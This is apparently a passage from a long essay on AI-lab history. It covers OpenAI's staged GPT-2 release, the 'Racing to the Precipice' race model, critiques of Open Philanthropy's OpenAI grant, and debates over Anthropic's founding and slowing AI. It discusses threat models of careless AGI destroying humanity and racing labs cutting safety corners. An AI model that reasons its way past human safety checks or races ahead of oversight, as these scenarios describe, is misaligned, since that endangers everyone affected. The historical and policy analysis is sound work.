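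OpenAI announced the change of policy in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. It wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Sutskever had written something similar privately two years before. The Charter clause does not mention competition with Google.

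The first test came on 14 February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening, it could continue for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version and withhold the full model, its training data and the training code. It quoted the Charter clause and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early case of the concerns behind the clause.

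The dangers OpenAI listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. None involves an AI that escapes human control. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

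It then released larger versions in stages, in May, August and November. Between stages, outside researchers studied what the model could do:

- At Cornell, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 percent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked the best samples first, as a propagandist would.
- By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some other developers, including the Allen Institute for AI, were copying its staged approach with models of their own.
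- At the Middlebury Institute, researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their cause.
- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output. The company had estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate.

In November OpenAI released the full model. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and readers rated the full model's output only slightly more credible than that of the version already available, 6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale.

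### Complaints from the other direction

OpenAI had moved towards what Alexander wanted, but it immediately met critics who wanted the reverse. Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later co-founded Anthropic, recalled the reaction five years later in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that people saw the partial release as strange marketing for a trinket, as an offence against academic norms and the "Open" in OpenAI, or as the work of clueless young people making claims about a world they did not understand.

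*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), one of the more careful objections, appeared the next day on the site of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning. Its author set out a case for release because that side had so far received little thoughtful input, but was not ready to say whether OpenAI should have released the model.

Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that secrecy was the wrong remedy for GPT-2 because it was a deceptive technology rather than a destructive one. Society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, because knowing about them does not protect anyone. But a deceptive technology, such as photo fakery, loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people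 knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done little harm because everybody knows about it.

He also doubted that the model was good enough to be dangerous. In OpenAI's showpiece, a news story about unicorns, the animals have one distinctive horn in the first sentence and four in the next. He thought the precedent would hurt science, because researchers build on one another's code and use it to check extraordinary claims. If a lab as influential as OpenAI stopped sharing, others might follow. If OpenAI needed a delay, he wrote, it should commit to a release date.

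*OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, rejected the comparison with Photoshop. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

Zhang's forecasts did well. He had written that other people independently replicate any discovery within years, if not months. In August 2019 Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had replicated the full model at Brown University and were giving it away. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, the two graduate students who did it had no background in language modelling. Clark suspects that the delay encouraged such efforts because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong, and that simply releasing the model would have led to fewer replications.

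The result on misuse is more mixed. Clark thinks everything on OpenAI's list eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less serious effects than he and his colleagues had expected. He wrote in 2024 that the most disruptive use so far, mass-producing poor-quality text to make money, was not on their list. He also thinks withholding GPT-2 could not have worked for long. By his rough figures, training it cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later.

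Zhang therefore has about as good a claim to foresight as Alexander, although he gave OpenAI the opposite advice. Whichever way OpenAI decided, a respectable critic had already objected. If it had published the full model in February 2019 and some government had used it to flood an election with propaganda, people would now be quoting Alexander's essay and Sutskever's email as proof that OpenAI had known better, and hardly anyone would remember Zhang.

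In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, draws a different lesson. He warns against dismissing the episode as a silly blunder without working out what was wrong with the decision. He fears that people who learn only that caution is embarrassing will respond too late when it matters.

### The paid interface and the partial return

OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, but in 2020 it kept GPT-3, a far more capable successor, on its own computers. As its first product, it sold access to the model through an interface on which other developers could build applications. In its comment on open model weights to the NTIA, a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) recalled that it did this partly to help pay for its research and partly so that it could cut off people who misused the model, which is impossible once they have their own copy. With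 Microsoft's help, it later disrupted government-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it argued that it could not have done so if they had been running the models on their own hardware.

Both motives would lead to the same policy, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more. Either way, by 2020 OpenAI was doing much of what Alexander had wanted. The careless developer in his essay could no longer download the lab's best system. It is hard to blame anything that went wrong afterwards on a refusal to listen to him about openness.

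In March 2025 OpenAI gave a new explanation for holding back GPT-2. It said it had expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, so it made sense to practise on weak systems with more care than they seemed to need. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. According to The Decoder, OpenAI called the GPT-2 decision an example of "outsized caution". Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research who had worked on the release, accused the company of rewriting history. The 2019 announcement gives Brundage some support, since OpenAI justified the delay there by citing the risk of spam and fake news and did not mention a sudden jump.

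If the new account is nevertheless right, Sutskever's 2016 worry about openness no longer explains why OpenAI keeps its leading models closed. He thought openness would be dangerous in a hard takeoff, which OpenAI has since stopped expecting. It now keeps the models closed because of revenue and misuse, which hardly figured in the argument with Alexander.

OpenAI has become a little more open again. It had continued to release some smaller or specialized systems, such as the speech recognizer Whisper. In spring 2025 its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced plans for a capable open language model, its first since GPT-2 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He gave commercial reasons, saying that start-ups wanted to adapt models to special tasks, run them on their own machines and keep control of their data. Later that year OpenAI released open-weight models, which anyone can download and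 run.

In April 2026 Altman published new principles for OpenAI. According to The Decoder, one of them explicitly reserves the right to change course. Ten years earlier, Bostrom had argued that openness guarantees little if a lab can end it at will, and his argument applies to the reopening too.

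## Who warned in 2017 that backing OpenAI would feed a race?

In spring 2017, after Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI, the blogger Ben Hoffman argued that OpenAI was making a race more likely, and that people who wanted AI to be safe were helping to pay for it. Alexander, by contrast, had described OpenAI as a response to a race that had already begun. OpenAI could answer the objections to openness by publishing less, but that would not satisfy anyone who thought a second strong laboratory was dangerous in itself.

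### A model of racing teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already explained in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) why more competitors could mean more danger. They published it first as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and again in a journal in 2016, so the argument was available well before the grant.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

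A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe, working AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε*, there are two effects:

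- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. An extra win is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because with probability *s* the AI works and the success is its own instead of a rival's.
- In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster, by *ε*.

The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, skill matters so much that no team gains by cutting corners, and every team is completely safe.

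When *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each settle on *s* = 1/2, so there is an even chance of disaster. If a third team joins, *s* falls to 1/3 and the chance of disaster rises to 2/3, because each team wins less often and so loses less by making its own AI riskier.

Knowing more about one another makes the teams less safe. If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable one wins, but it can be only as cautious as its lead over the runner-up allows. With two teams in this example, the lead averages 1/3, and the chance of disaster is 2/3 instead of 1/2.

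| Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 6 | 83% | 86% |

A team without rivals would have no reason to skimp on safety. Going from one team to two therefore adds 50 percentage points of risk in the ignorant case, while going from five to six adds about 3. Much of the argument over OpenAI was about whether it was more like a second team or a sixth.

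The percentages follow from the model's assumptions that carelessness saves time and that the first AI determines the outcome, so they are not forecasts. In one case, the model also shows extra teams making disaster less likely. This happens when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a large field is unlikely to have a weak winner.

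Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams, and lowering enmity by building trust or sharing discoveries. Enmity can matter more than the number of teams. In the ignorant case, three teams with *e* = 1/2 face a one-in-three chance of disaster, which is lower than the chance for two teams with *e* = 1. So a newcomer could make the race safer if it made the competitors care less about who won.

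### What Open Philanthropy wanted from OpenAI

OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support of $10 million a year instead. Karnofsky would visit about once a week and, with one other board member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He expected to argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do, for analysis of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research.

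The funder wanted a close relationship with an organization outside academia and government that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It expected such organizations to make safety research respectable, give people a place to do it, and influence policy if transformative AI seemed near.

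Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI broadly. It wrote that this might turn out to be a good strategy, but that the opposite might be true if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secure. OpenAI had since published material closer to this view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It had evidently taken the objection to openness seriously, since it listed only three sources, Alexander's essay and two from OpenAI itself.

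The grant page doesn't mention the danger of a race, but Open Philanthropy almost certainly knew of it, because it was already funding FHI, where the race model came from, and hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with FHI. Yet one of its questions for later review was whether OpenAI was still among the few leading groups in talent and in its chances of reaching transformative AI. A yes would have counted in favour of the partnership, even though in the race model a strong new competitor makes the others less careful. The other questions were whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities or the funder's thinking, and how far the two still agreed. None of the questions covered how DeepMind or anyone else had reacted to OpenAI.

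OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication, which may have discouraged a frank discussion of the harm OpenAI could do. But Open Philanthropy wrote that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership. If Open Philanthropy had been privately worried about a race, it would have had some reason to leave that sentence out.

### Hoffman's two cases

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a blog post by Hoffman, argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research was on the path to superintelligence. Readers were arguing in the comments by 3 April 2017. Hoffman wrote that highly informed people should be very uncertain about AI and that he would not be surprised to change his mind. He had once shared a house with Paul Christiano, the OpenAI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy.

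On that assumption, Hoffman argued that having a rival made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone. DeepMind had been the leading laboratory, far enough ahead to stop and check its work before doing something dangerous. OpenAI had become a credible close competitor and, as Alexander had warned, its publications could help less careful ones. Hoffman described how two well-meaning teams could push each other into recklessness. One fears that the other will release something dangerous, so it skips some safety steps to get there first. The other notices the hurry and, trusting itself more than its rival, releases an AI that is probably safe but that it has not finished checking.

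This corresponds to going from one team to two in the model, which Hoffman did not cite. He shared Alexander's assumption about speed, since he thought the main problem arose in a fast takeoff.

Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's research was largely irrelevant to superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would be presenting ordinary AI research as a route to safe superintelligence, drawing money and attention away from groups such as MIRI and FHI that worked on alignment directly. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI more than its recent grants to MIRI, FHI and two other safety organizations combined. Karnofsky would spend time on OpenAI that he might have spent elsewhere. People new to AI safety would find it harder to discover the difficult long-run problems, because an organization devoted mainly to making AI more capable would dominate the field's public image.

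So Hoffman, who warned most clearly about a race, thought wasted talent was the more likely danger. His claims about a race also concerned OpenAI's existence, which Open Philanthropy had not brought about, and he discussed the grant mainly in his argument about diversion. He found it puzzling that good people had spent money on the thing most likely to worsen the problem they cared about, but he did not estimate how much the grant would speed OpenAI up.

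His preference for the second case was reasonable given the evidence available in 2017. In the LessWrong thread, a commenter who had worked at a machine-learning start-up wrote that models still struggled with fairly simple language tasks. People there took the long-run risk seriously, but nobody could imagine how solving such problems would suddenly produce a general superintelligence. Hoffman had also posted *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on LessWrong.

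### Was there already a race?

One commenter on Hoffman's blog said it was factually wrong to describe a two-party race. If OpenAI counted as a competitor, then so did the AI groups at Facebook and Google Brain, and probably those at Microsoft and Baidu, all of which were older than OpenAI. A prominent researcher had also just left OpenAI to return to Google Brain. That list made OpenAI about the sixth competitor, and adding it would raise the risk in the worked example from 80 to 83 percent. Hoffman conceded that he might have overestimated DeepMind, perhaps because Hassabis was good at self-promotion, and said Open Philanthropy seemed to have made the same mistake.

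Andrew Schreiber, another commenter, agreed that an arms race was coming but blamed AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It had beaten the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one and then won sixty games in a row against other professionals. Go matters far more in East Asia than chess does in the West, and Schreiber expected governments there to respond. A different commenter wrote that AlphaGo had already been used to justify Korean investment in AI. Schreiber thought it was too late to hold the technology back and that the best hope was to make progress on safety as fast as possible. He considered OpenAI a "massive boon" for that work.

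Schreiber's point weakens the case against OpenAI, but it doesn't clear the safety community, which had also helped DeepMind get started. If AlphaGo set off the race, the blame shifts to that earlier strategic bet.

On LessWrong, someone asked why Hoffman was worried about DeepMind and OpenAI when the real contest would be between secret American and Chinese government projects. Another participant answered that the number of competitors would still matter, because if there were only a few, they might negotiate a settlement or keep up a cautious standoff.

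Christiano, speaking only for himself, gave the most detailed reply. He agreed that coordinating *N* + 1 groups is generally harder than coordinating *N*, but thought that Hoffman overstated the effect and that a sufficiently well-intentioned newcomer was nearly as likely to improve coordination as to harm it. He asked whether Hoffman, if he were Musk and believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to do something destructive, would really leave AI to them because another competitor makes things worse, all else being equal. Christiano thought the real disagreement was over whether OpenAI would be more committed than the others to making AI go well.

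Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves this possibility out, since all its teams have the same motives. But Christiano's answer depends heavily on OpenAI staying well-intentioned, and he offered no particular reason to expect that it would. Every founder of a new laboratory can also reason as his imaginary Musk does. If several founders distrust one another, they will end up competing because each wants to protect the world from the others.

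Christiano argued that openness had little effect on the race. He thought a monopoly on AI had always been unlikely, and that future competitors would need hardware and researchers far more than access to the results of 2017. He agreed that an unconditional promise to publish everything could become a problem.

Hoffman replied that if OpenAI was not one of a very few leaders, its main effect was to absorb undeserved excitement. This shifted his objection from the race to the diversion of resources, and there he and Christiano disagreed about what alignment research should look like. Christiano wanted to align systems built with existing machine-learning methods, and gave his own approach roughly even odds of working. Hoffman thought it more than 50 percent likely that MIRI was right that general AI would need a qualitatively different kind of safety work. Sarah Constantin, another participant,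 feared that OpenAI's prominence would persuade technical people that the easier problem was the whole problem, especially since it let them keep their ordinary careers. Christiano conceded that OpenAI was "not investing much in alignment" at the time.

Some evidence of cooperation soon appeared. In June a blogger called Aceso Under Glass, a friend of Dario Amodei's, returned to the thread to point out that OpenAI and DeepMind were collaborating on safety research. And in October Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2017), compared with $500,000 the year before.

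### The price of a board seat

Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI more than money for its seat. Some people thought the seat was cheap, since $30 million was only 3 percent of the billion dollars that OpenAI expected to have. Hoffman reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project.

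Aceso Under Glass objected that OpenAI had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and asked for evidence that it needed anyone's approval. The objection also suggested that OpenAI might have given Karnofsky a seat for free, and charged a fee only to make it easier to turn others away. Hoffman replied that he was thinking about the following year. Someone deciding where to put resources would see that Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI as part of its safety programme and take that as approval. If the other safety organizations that Open Philanthropy funded also kept quiet about OpenAI's problems, that person would see a consensus.

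Another commenter questioned the 3 percent figure, arguing that the billion dollars had only been pledged, so the grant might matter a good deal in the short term. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its functional expenses, which implies total spending of a little over $30 million. The grant's $10 million a year was nearly a third of that.

Hoffman answered that his original objection would then apply, because Open Philanthropy would be substantially enlarging an organization that increased the risk. He could argue against the grant whether the money was large or small, but the two arguments are not equally well supported. The sums are on record, but in 2017 the value of the endorsement was a guess about how other people would react.

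On LessWrong, readers of *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* asked why OpenAI had received sixty times as much as MIRI had in 2016. One suggested that machine-learning researchers cost more than mathematicians. Someone replied that Open Philanthropy had said it was mainly buying influence, so OpenAI's costs could not explain the amount.

Constantin wrote that, to an outsider, Open Philanthropy's largest grant ever looked like nepotism, because it had gone to an organization employing two of Karnofsky's friends and housemates. Open Philanthropy had disclosed these ties. She did not mind friendships suggesting whom to consider, but she wanted some impersonal test before a grant was made, and the grant page contained no survey of people and organizations working on AI safety. Aceso Under Glass answered that the other leading developers were companies or government bodies, which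 could not take donations, and that Open Philanthropy was trying to cause as much change as possible, not to award a prize in a fair competition.

Constantin's other criticism, that outsiders cannot check whether giving money to influence someone does any good, has held up better. Any good it does happens "behind closed doors", whereas a funder that gives to the best charity can show the public what the charity achieved.

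### What did the grant change?

Karnofsky defended the grant in January 2023, when Patel asked him on the Dwarkesh Podcast about giving that might do harm (Patel 2023, *Holden Karnofsky*). He said some people thought OpenAI had made the world worse by advancing and hyping AI, which left less time to prepare. He agreed that faster progress was bad, all else being equal, but said OpenAI had also set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place. He added that the grant was a separate matter, because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

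The claim about a replacement company matters most, but it is hard to test. If another company would have done the same research at the same time, OpenAI did no harm and brought some concern for safety. If the replacement would have come three years later, OpenAI left the world with three fewer years before that research was done. Karnofsky gave no estimate. He was also not a neutral judge, since he was working at Anthropic by the time Wiblin interviewed him and mentioned in the interview that his wife and brother-in-law had both worked on GPT-3.

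He argued that a funder will sometimes cause harm it did not intend, but should not act on a badly mistaken theory when a little more research would have exposed the mistake. This standard is close to asking whether the harm was foreseeable. Hoffman's post came too late to inform a grant announced in March 2017, but the race model was already available.

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, defended the grant more narrowly. When someone on a forum for effective altruists asked how the funder had used its board seat, he replied that people wrongly imagined the grant had helped bring OpenAI into existence. After rereading some of the correspondence from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, so that its next fundraising and its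 for-profit company, both of which came in 2019, would have arrived earlier, or that the original donors might have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed AI down, and was quite sceptical that it had sped anything up.

An anonymous participant answered that most critics were comparing the real OpenAI with one that had less money or worse terms from investors, and so might have moved more slowly, rather than with a world without OpenAI. To the participant, a board seat seemed a lot to give up if OpenAI could raise money on better terms. Moskovitz replied that young organizations routinely give seats to major backers. He remembered Altman's attitude as being that he would love to have Open Philanthropy on board, with "no worries if not".

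Another critic asked whether, without its $30 million grant, OpenAI would have run out of money before producing something impressive enough to win Microsoft's later $1 billion investment. He compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of a spectacular result. The grant paid for thirty draws. If OpenAI could otherwise have afforded a hundred, the grant raised its chance of at least one success from 63 to 73 percent. If it could have afforded a thousand, it would almost certainly have succeeded without the grant.

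Moskovitz thought the urn analogy was bad. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI company, and had watched it raise money on a good story and smaller achievements. Without the grant, OpenAI would have needed to find another $30 million, not a billion, and it could in theory have called on its founders' pledges. This is a fair reply, but by his own account the money had some importance. If OpenAI would have had to raise more money sooner without the grant, then the grant gave it more time for research. Whether that sped up AI depends on whether investors in 2017 or 2018 would have supplied as much, and Moskovitz's experience is better evidence on that than the analogy.

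In another discussion, a defender of the grant, who thought it quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, guessed that people with effective-altruist motives working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He did not think the grant was why most of them were there, and he believed their presence had probably done more good than harm. But if he was even roughly right about the size of the effect, Hoffman's worry about the endorsement mattered more than the 3 percent.

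The defenders weighed Karnofsky's influence on the board against any such harm. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz was unsure what he could legally disclose, and said it was difficult to establish what any board member had changed. Another participant remembered hearing from someone at Open Philanthropy that the board seat had led to good changes, which a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from describing.

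## Who warned that Anthropic would speed up the race?

Anthropic's founders had just left a safety-minded laboratory, so they knew how one might change. Dario Amodei had co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) announced his departure on 29 December, noting that it had introduced GPT-3 and launched its first commercial product that year. The people leaving had told OpenAI that their project would probably involve less product development and more research.

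According to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei wanted to build a more trusted model. In *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak quotes him describing a bet on "scaling plus safety", where scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. His group had been making this bet inside OpenAI and wanted a whole organization to make it. The founders therefore meant to build powerful models from the start, and anyone who thought a new competitor was dangerous in itself had grounds to object at once.

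### Private doubts, public quiet

Hardly anyone objected in public. In the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, commenters worried about OpenAI. One thought the departures made it more likely that OpenAI was increasing the risk, and others wondered which safety researchers would also leave. Nobody in the thread objected to the new project or asked how it would affect competition.

Even Yudkowsky was fairly kind about Anthropic. In September 2021, four months after the company's public launch, he answered anonymous questions about AGI. He expected the technology to spread within a year or two of its invention to somebody who would run it carelessly and kill everyone. But he named DeepMind and Anthropic as places whose leaders would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world, and he could imagine Anthropic holding back if it were the second to build AGI. He complained that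 it might not be interested in anything except "stack more layers". He also saw little point in stirring up public fear to slow AI down, since he didn't know what anyone would do with the extra time.

Some people had doubts about a race but kept them private. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written on LessWrong for many years, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round. He has said he did not want to signal that another AI laboratory was a good idea, or that he expected its leaders to be careful enough. He had formed his view of Amodei from a private document about scaling, "The Big Blob of Compute", and thought it would be bad manners to discuss it publicly. He first mentioned the refusal publicly in 2023, so it can't count as an objection made at the time. The decision was expensive, since the round valued Anthropic at $1 billion and by 2025 the company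 was planning one at $170 billion.

Jaan Tallinn, who led the round, also worried about signalling approval and discussed the investment with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI at around that time, but he invested anyway. He has since argued that refusing would not have stopped Anthropic, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that he could spend his profits on AI safety. He concedes that having safety-minded investors may have helped the company recruit at first. One of his critics thinks this mattered a great deal, because early employees joined a company that safety people seemed to endorse. Hoffman had made the same argument in 2017 about OpenAI's board seat.

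So at least one of the main backers had considered the objection before funding Anthropic. Someone reading only the public record from 2021 would think nobody had, and that gap supports Ngo's suspicion that there were more doubters than the record shows.

### Alexander: they keep founding labs, and we should let them be

On 29 April 2022 Anthropic announced a second funding round, of $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Anthropic then had a team of 40, so the round came to $14.5 million per person. It wanted the money for large-scale safety experiments on models that need a lot of computing power.

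That August, Scott Alexander asked on his blog why the AI safety community didn't fight the AI companies. He imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety worked like this, and that people in it both tolerated the AI companies and kept starting them.

DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, may have hoped to gather the best researchers in one place so that nobody needed to hurry. Google had since been taking away its autonomy. Alexander wrote that OpenAI's creation "probably started a race" with DeepMind, though in 2015 he had feared that OpenAI was a desperate response to a race already under way. Anthropic was the third lab. He mentioned its $580 million in funding and its reassuring statements about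 culture and governance. He reported that well-informed people disagreed about whether it had already followed the same path as the other two, and he thought it was "probably only a matter of time".

This is the clearest public prediction from before ChatGPT that Anthropic would change course. Alexander was extrapolating from two earlier laboratories. He gave no date or mechanism, and did not say what Anthropic would do differently.

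He nevertheless advised against turning on the companies, for several reasons:

- A campaign to shame AI companies would do most harm to those capable of shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, firms that cared less, such as Facebook, would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044.
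- Regulation might slow every American company. The large ones might even welcome rules that only they could afford to follow. But such rules would not bind China, so the next choice might be China in 2048.
- An agreement with China sounded very hard. When he said so to people who worked on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he admitted that they had a point.
- The companies paid for good safety teams and let them study the latest models. Most AI researchers outside the companies were neutral or friendly towards safety work, and a campaign against AI research might make them hostile. Friendly companies might also agree to stopgaps, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and Hassabis had talked of slowing down near superintelligence.

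He called the case for breaking the alliance "pretty slim".

The argument about 2040 and 2044 depends on two probabilities that Alexander did not estimate: the chance that a careful company building AI in 2040 causes a disaster, and the chance that a careless one does in 2044, after four more years of alignment research. A delay that hands the lead to Facebook is worthwhile if the second probability is lower. He acknowledged that he had made up the dates, and that thirty years of research might change the answer if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060.

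Alexander's forecast about Anthropic also weakens his advice. If careful labs predictably become ordinary ones, OpenAI or Anthropic in 2040 may be no more careful than Facebook, and protecting its lead achieves little. And his reason for not attacking the three existing labs doesn't justify having founded the third. Dai refused to invest in Anthropic, and someone could accept everything Alexander wrote and still have made the same choice.

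### Grace: restraint is ordinary

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, replied on 22 December, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, with *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She objected first to a double standard. People in AI safety, she wrote, had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, and when that proved hard, they dismissed the idea of stopping dangerous AI because it would involve coordinating too many people. She was not sure that anyone should try to slow AI down, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and the idea deserved more than a quick dismissal.

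Alexander's choice between OpenAI, Facebook and China assumes that somebody will build advanced AI soon whatever anyone does. Grace disputed this with examples of valuable technologies that people had held back. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Even without a treaty, countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic enhancement, though either might make them more competitive. Technologies can also be delayed without anyone objecting to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn this into a drug until 1939.

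She also classed AI that would destroy its makers with useless inventions, because there is no economic pressure to build a machine that ruins its owner. The risk is that people build one without realizing it. If so, persuading them of the danger also reduces their reason to race. Treating AI development as a contest for a prize leaves out this possibility.

People could also slow AI down without attacking their friends. Grace's list included asking funders and chip makers to stop helping, moving researchers to safer projects, limiting the supply of computing power, and changing scientific publishing so that researchers could get credit for discoveries without revealing them. Physicists had made a similar publishing arrangement in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from Germany.

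Grace's examples show that economic forces are often weaker than people suppose, but they are weaker evidence about AI after ChatGPT. Penicillin was delayed because nobody was trying very hard, whereas by the end of 2022 several rich companies were working hard to build better language models, and most of them did not believe the product would kill them. Her argument would have been easier to act on in 2017 or 2021, when fewer companies had committed themselves.

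The first option on her list was not to advance AI oneself, "by devoting your life or millions of dollars to it". She noted that people in AI safety often considered this option already. Yet members of the same community had put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic.

### Anthropic's answer

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic expected the computing power used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years. It wrote that, if earlier trends held, abilities would improve considerably more than they had from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The company put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said nobody knew how to train such systems to reliably behave well. It acknowledged that rapid progress might set off races in which companies or countries deployed systems they could not trust.

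Anthropic argued that it needed large models because some dangers appear only in them and some safety techniques work only with them. In one technique, AI systems debate each other so that a person can judge which is right, which is not much use if the systems cannot argue well. By this reasoning, a laboratory without frontier models would be studying the wrong thing. Such models are expensive, so the laboratory has to raise money and, in practice, sell something.

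Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment was, and distinguished an optimistic case in which existing methods nearly suffice, a pessimistic one in which the problem is essentially unsolvable, and a range in between. One of its researchers wrote in the LessWrong discussion that staff, on average, gave the three roughly equal weight, and that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic case was "absolutely terrifying". Anthropic said that if evidence showed the pessimistic case was true, it would try to raise the alarm and might direct its efforts towards halting AI progress. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models above certain levels of ability only if it could meet safety standards.

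Amodei later added the hope of a "race to the top", in which a company with good safety practices shames or tempts its rivals into copying them. In the 2013 race model, a strong competitor makes the others less careful. A strong and careful competitor could have the opposite effect if customers, employees and governments come to expect other companies to match its practices.

One reader of *Core Views* objected that giving equal weight to three scenarios let Anthropic justify scaling whatever the evidence. Scaling would be fairly safe in the optimistic scenario, produce useful research in the middle one, and help the company sound the alarm in the pessimistic one. The same reader thought Anthropic's own evidence supported more caution. The company's researchers had found that models almost always fail to add three-digit numbers until, at a slightly larger size, they get 80 percent right.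 The reader argued that if abilities can appear this abruptly, a safety company should stop scaling until it works out what changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In 2026 another commenter called this a missed opportunity, because the improvements in newer models are too vague to study in the same way.

*My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, a sympathetic reconstruction from 2023, offers a partial defence. If language models do not lead to AGI, Anthropic's safety research will be less useful, but its effect on the race will also matter less, because faster progress in language models will not bring AGI much closer. If language models do lead to AGI, both the research and the effect on the race matter, and the defence gives no reason to think that the research matters more.

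### The objections of 2023

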